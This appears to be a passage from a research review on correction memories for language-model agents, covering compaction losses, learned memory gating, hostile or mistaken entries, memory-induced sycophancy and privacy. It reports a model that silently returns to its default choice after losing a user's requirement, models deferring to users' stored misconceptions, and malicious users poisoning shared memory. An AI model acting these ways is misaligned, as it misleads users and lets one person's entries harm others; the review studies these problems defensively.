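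AgingBench also offers a way to find out which part of a system failed. It measures accuracy under three conditions: as the system normally runs (A₁), with perfect retrieval from its own store (A₂), and with the original evidence placed directly in the prompt (A₃). The total error is then the sum of three parts:

1 − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + (1 − A₃)

The errors come from retrieving, storing or using the information. If the three accuracies were 50%, 70% and 90%, better retrieval could recover at most 20 points, and fixing how the system writes entries could recover as much.

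These scores are probably higher than users would see in practice, because they come from direct questions. Accuracy fell when the model needed the same fact for a task, such as writing an email to the user's gym. Most corrections matter in tasks like this, where the user doesn't mention the correction again.

### Corrections lost in summaries

When a conversation fills the context window, many systems replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 facts into about 3,000 characters and then tested it on 20 of the facts. It answered 40% correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 60%.

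That result is hard to accept as reported, because the summary had room for only 1.5 characters per fact. In their comparison of four models, the same Claude model scored 25% when the text was halved and 0% when it was cut to a fifth. They don't explain the difference. The general finding is better supported, since none of the four models scored above 45% when the text was cut to a fifth.

Their test of project constraints is closer to a correction memory. They scattered 20 unusual requirements through an 88-turn conversation, including a client's ban on Redis, a popular database. Claude kept 91% of them after one round of compaction, 62% after two, and 46% after three. Claude had reported losing facts, but when it lost a requirement, it returned to its usual choice without saying so. Users mostly correct a model when they dislike its usual choice, so a model that loses a correction is likely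 to return to that choice without telling them.

In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 62.0% of general knowledge survived three rounds of compaction, but only 36.3% of corrections to procedures and 31.5% of facts about events did. Training the model on the conversations preserved much more, including 78.2% of the facts about events. But changing the weights repeatedly has its own risks. According to *ManiEdit*, competing weight editors severely damaged a model's general abilities within 100 to 200 successive edits, and newer edits partly erased older ones.

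A reminder doesn't last long in a summary either. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) showed a coding agent ten facts once and then deleted the source. None of the facts appeared in 106 of the summaries that followed. When a search by the agent happened to bring the facts back, the next two summaries contained all ten, but another round of summarising removed them again.

MemPrompt's table avoids this kind of loss because it stores each correction word for word outside the conversation. The loss returns if a model edits the table. In an experiment in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026), an agent that kept adding its own experience to its memory became less accurate than it was with no memory. Its performance stayed steady when its memory was frozen.

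### Learning what to store

Another way to control growth is to limit the number of entries. The simplest rule deletes the oldest first, but age is a poor guide to usefulness. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that recall under this rule was 46.8% when the memory could hold five entries and 22.7% when it could hold two. Better retrieval made no difference because the missing facts had been deleted.

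Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback*, instead trained a system to predict which facts would be useful. Let η be the probability that a later request will need a fact. Storing a useful fact gains b, storing a useless one costs c_s, and discarding a useful one costs c_m. Storing is the better choice when

bη − c_s(1 − η) ≥ −c_m η

which means when η ≥ c_s / (b + c_s + c_m). If the gain is 3 and the costs are 1 and 4, the system should store anything with at least a 12.5% chance of being useful.

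η is hard to estimate because the system gets feedback only on the facts it stores. It can record whether later requests use a stored fact, but it can't detect when discarding a fact was a mistake. The feedback is also late, because a fact that no request has used yet may still be useful next month.

Their method, Warm-Start UCB, starts with a simple model trained on other users and adjusts it for the current one. It gives unfamiliar kinds of facts a bonus so that it stores some and learns from the result. It counts a fact as useless if it goes unused for a fixed period. The table shows how often a useful fact was still in memory when a request needed it. All the methods deleted the oldest entry when the memory was full.

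| Method | 120 entries | 500 entries | 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| store everything | 20.2% | 50.8% | 73.8% |
| best method using GPT-5 mini as the judge | 19.7% | 45.6% | 63.5% |
| Warm-Start UCB | 25.2% | 56.1% | 76.5% |
| perfect knowledge of what will be useful | 54.3% | 97.5% | 100% |

Asking a language model what to keep worked less well than keeping everything, and the gap widened as the memory grew. Warm-Start UCB did better than both, but it beat keeping everything by only three to five points. A simple classifier was better at predicting which facts would be useful when it was trained on the user's own history rather than on other people's.

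These results come from synthetic conversations and measure only whether useful facts survive, not the harm done by bad entries. The method also treats every missed fact as equally serious, which would be dangerous for a correction about an allergy that comes up only once a year.

Madaan and colleagues suggest a different way to limit the memory's size. A developer could keep corrections in it for a week to several months, then retrain the model on what users reported.

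### Mistaken and hostile corrections

MemPrompt's experiments assumed that nobody would give hostile feedback. Madaan and colleagues warned that this assumption was unlikely to hold in deployment, and that a malicious user might take control of a system such as a home robot. The risk is greatest in a shared memory, where one person's entry can affect everyone who makes a similar request.

An entry can do harm even when nobody intends it, as happened when personal agents saved users' false claims. A system can reduce this risk by checking each entry before storing it.

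One version of TEPA tests each new entry on three tasks before adding it to the memory. The entry should help with the intended task, avoid harm in a contrasting case, and leave an unrelated task unaffected. This testing made the system more reliable when users' preferences changed. But an entry needs to pass only the first test and one of the other two, so it could enter the memory even if it damages the unrelated task.

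Spark, the memory system that Tablan and colleagues used at their simulated bank, filters out malicious and low-value contributions. Agents also report whether a retrieved entry was useful, which changes how highly Spark ranks it later. The bank experiment used only accurate feedback, so it doesn't show how well these defences work against false or hostile entries.

Any filter will also reject some honest corrections. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* recommends that tests of such filters measure both the harm prevented and the useful personalisation lost. For clarifications, a strict filter could easily do more harm than good, because an unusual request may be exactly what the user wants.

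### Does a memory make a model defer to mistaken users?

Language models often agree with users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. A memory can make it persist across conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as letting a user's stored beliefs or characteristics influence an answer that should not depend on them.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether memory makes models more sycophantic, using simulated users who expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Compared with putting the earlier conversation in the prompt, memory increased sycophancy by up to 40%, with increases for all three memory systems and all five model families.

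The main cause seems to be that the systems saved short statements from the user's messages without the surrounding text that corrected them. A later conversation then started with the misconception and no sign that anyone had challenged it. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to a memory system, which substantially reduced the problem without making the system worse at recalling facts.

MemPrompt's table also records only what the user said. This is reasonable for clarifications, since users know what they meant, but much riskier for factual corrections. An entry stating that a medicine is safe during pregnancy looks the same whether the user is a pharmacist or has misread a website. A developer can reduce this risk by storing factual claims separately and checking them, or by labelling them in the prompt as the user's claims.

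The size of the effect depends on the model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement with users, but found that adding context about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT-5.1. These experiments used memories of people's beliefs and personal details, so they don't show whether a memory containing only clarifications would have the same effect.

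A model can also act on a memory that doesn't exist. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this with questions that refer to things the user never said. This error is easier to check for with a correction memory, because a program can look up whether the user ever gave the instruction they now refer to.

### Privacy and deletion

Because the corrections are stored as text, an administrator can search for a person's name and delete every entry that contains it.

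Anyone who gains access to the table can read the same text. Even a clarification can be revealing. In an example from Madaan and colleagues, a user explains that by an interesting movie they mean one with romance in it. If the memory is shared, the system might add this remark to a stranger's prompt, and the model could then repeat it in the answer.

*AIM* (2026) tries to prevent this by classifying entries as private or shared. Preferences and personal requests stay private. The system shares information if somebody has marked it as shared or if a model judges that it would benefit everyone. The model could therefore share something the user expected to stay private. Each shared entry also carries its creator's ID, which makes it possible to find and delete that person's contributions but could also reveal who made them.

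A memory is safer if it never stores the most sensitive information. *Who Remembers What?* instructs the model not to save identity numbers or the values of passwords and other credentials, even in a private entry. Because a model may not follow this instruction, a developer should also scan new entries with ordinary code.

A memory can retire an outdated entry without deleting it. TEPA moves such entries to an archive where an administrator can check them later. *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory for long conversations, gives old facts less weight but keeps them by default in case they become relevant again. Both approaches make mistakes easier to reverse, but neither removes the information for a user who wants it gone.

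Merging entries makes deletion even harder. Spark can combine several related entries into a new one, and the new entry may keep part of a correction after the original is gone. To honour a deletion request, the system has to record the sources of each merged entry, then delete or rebuild every entry that used the correction.
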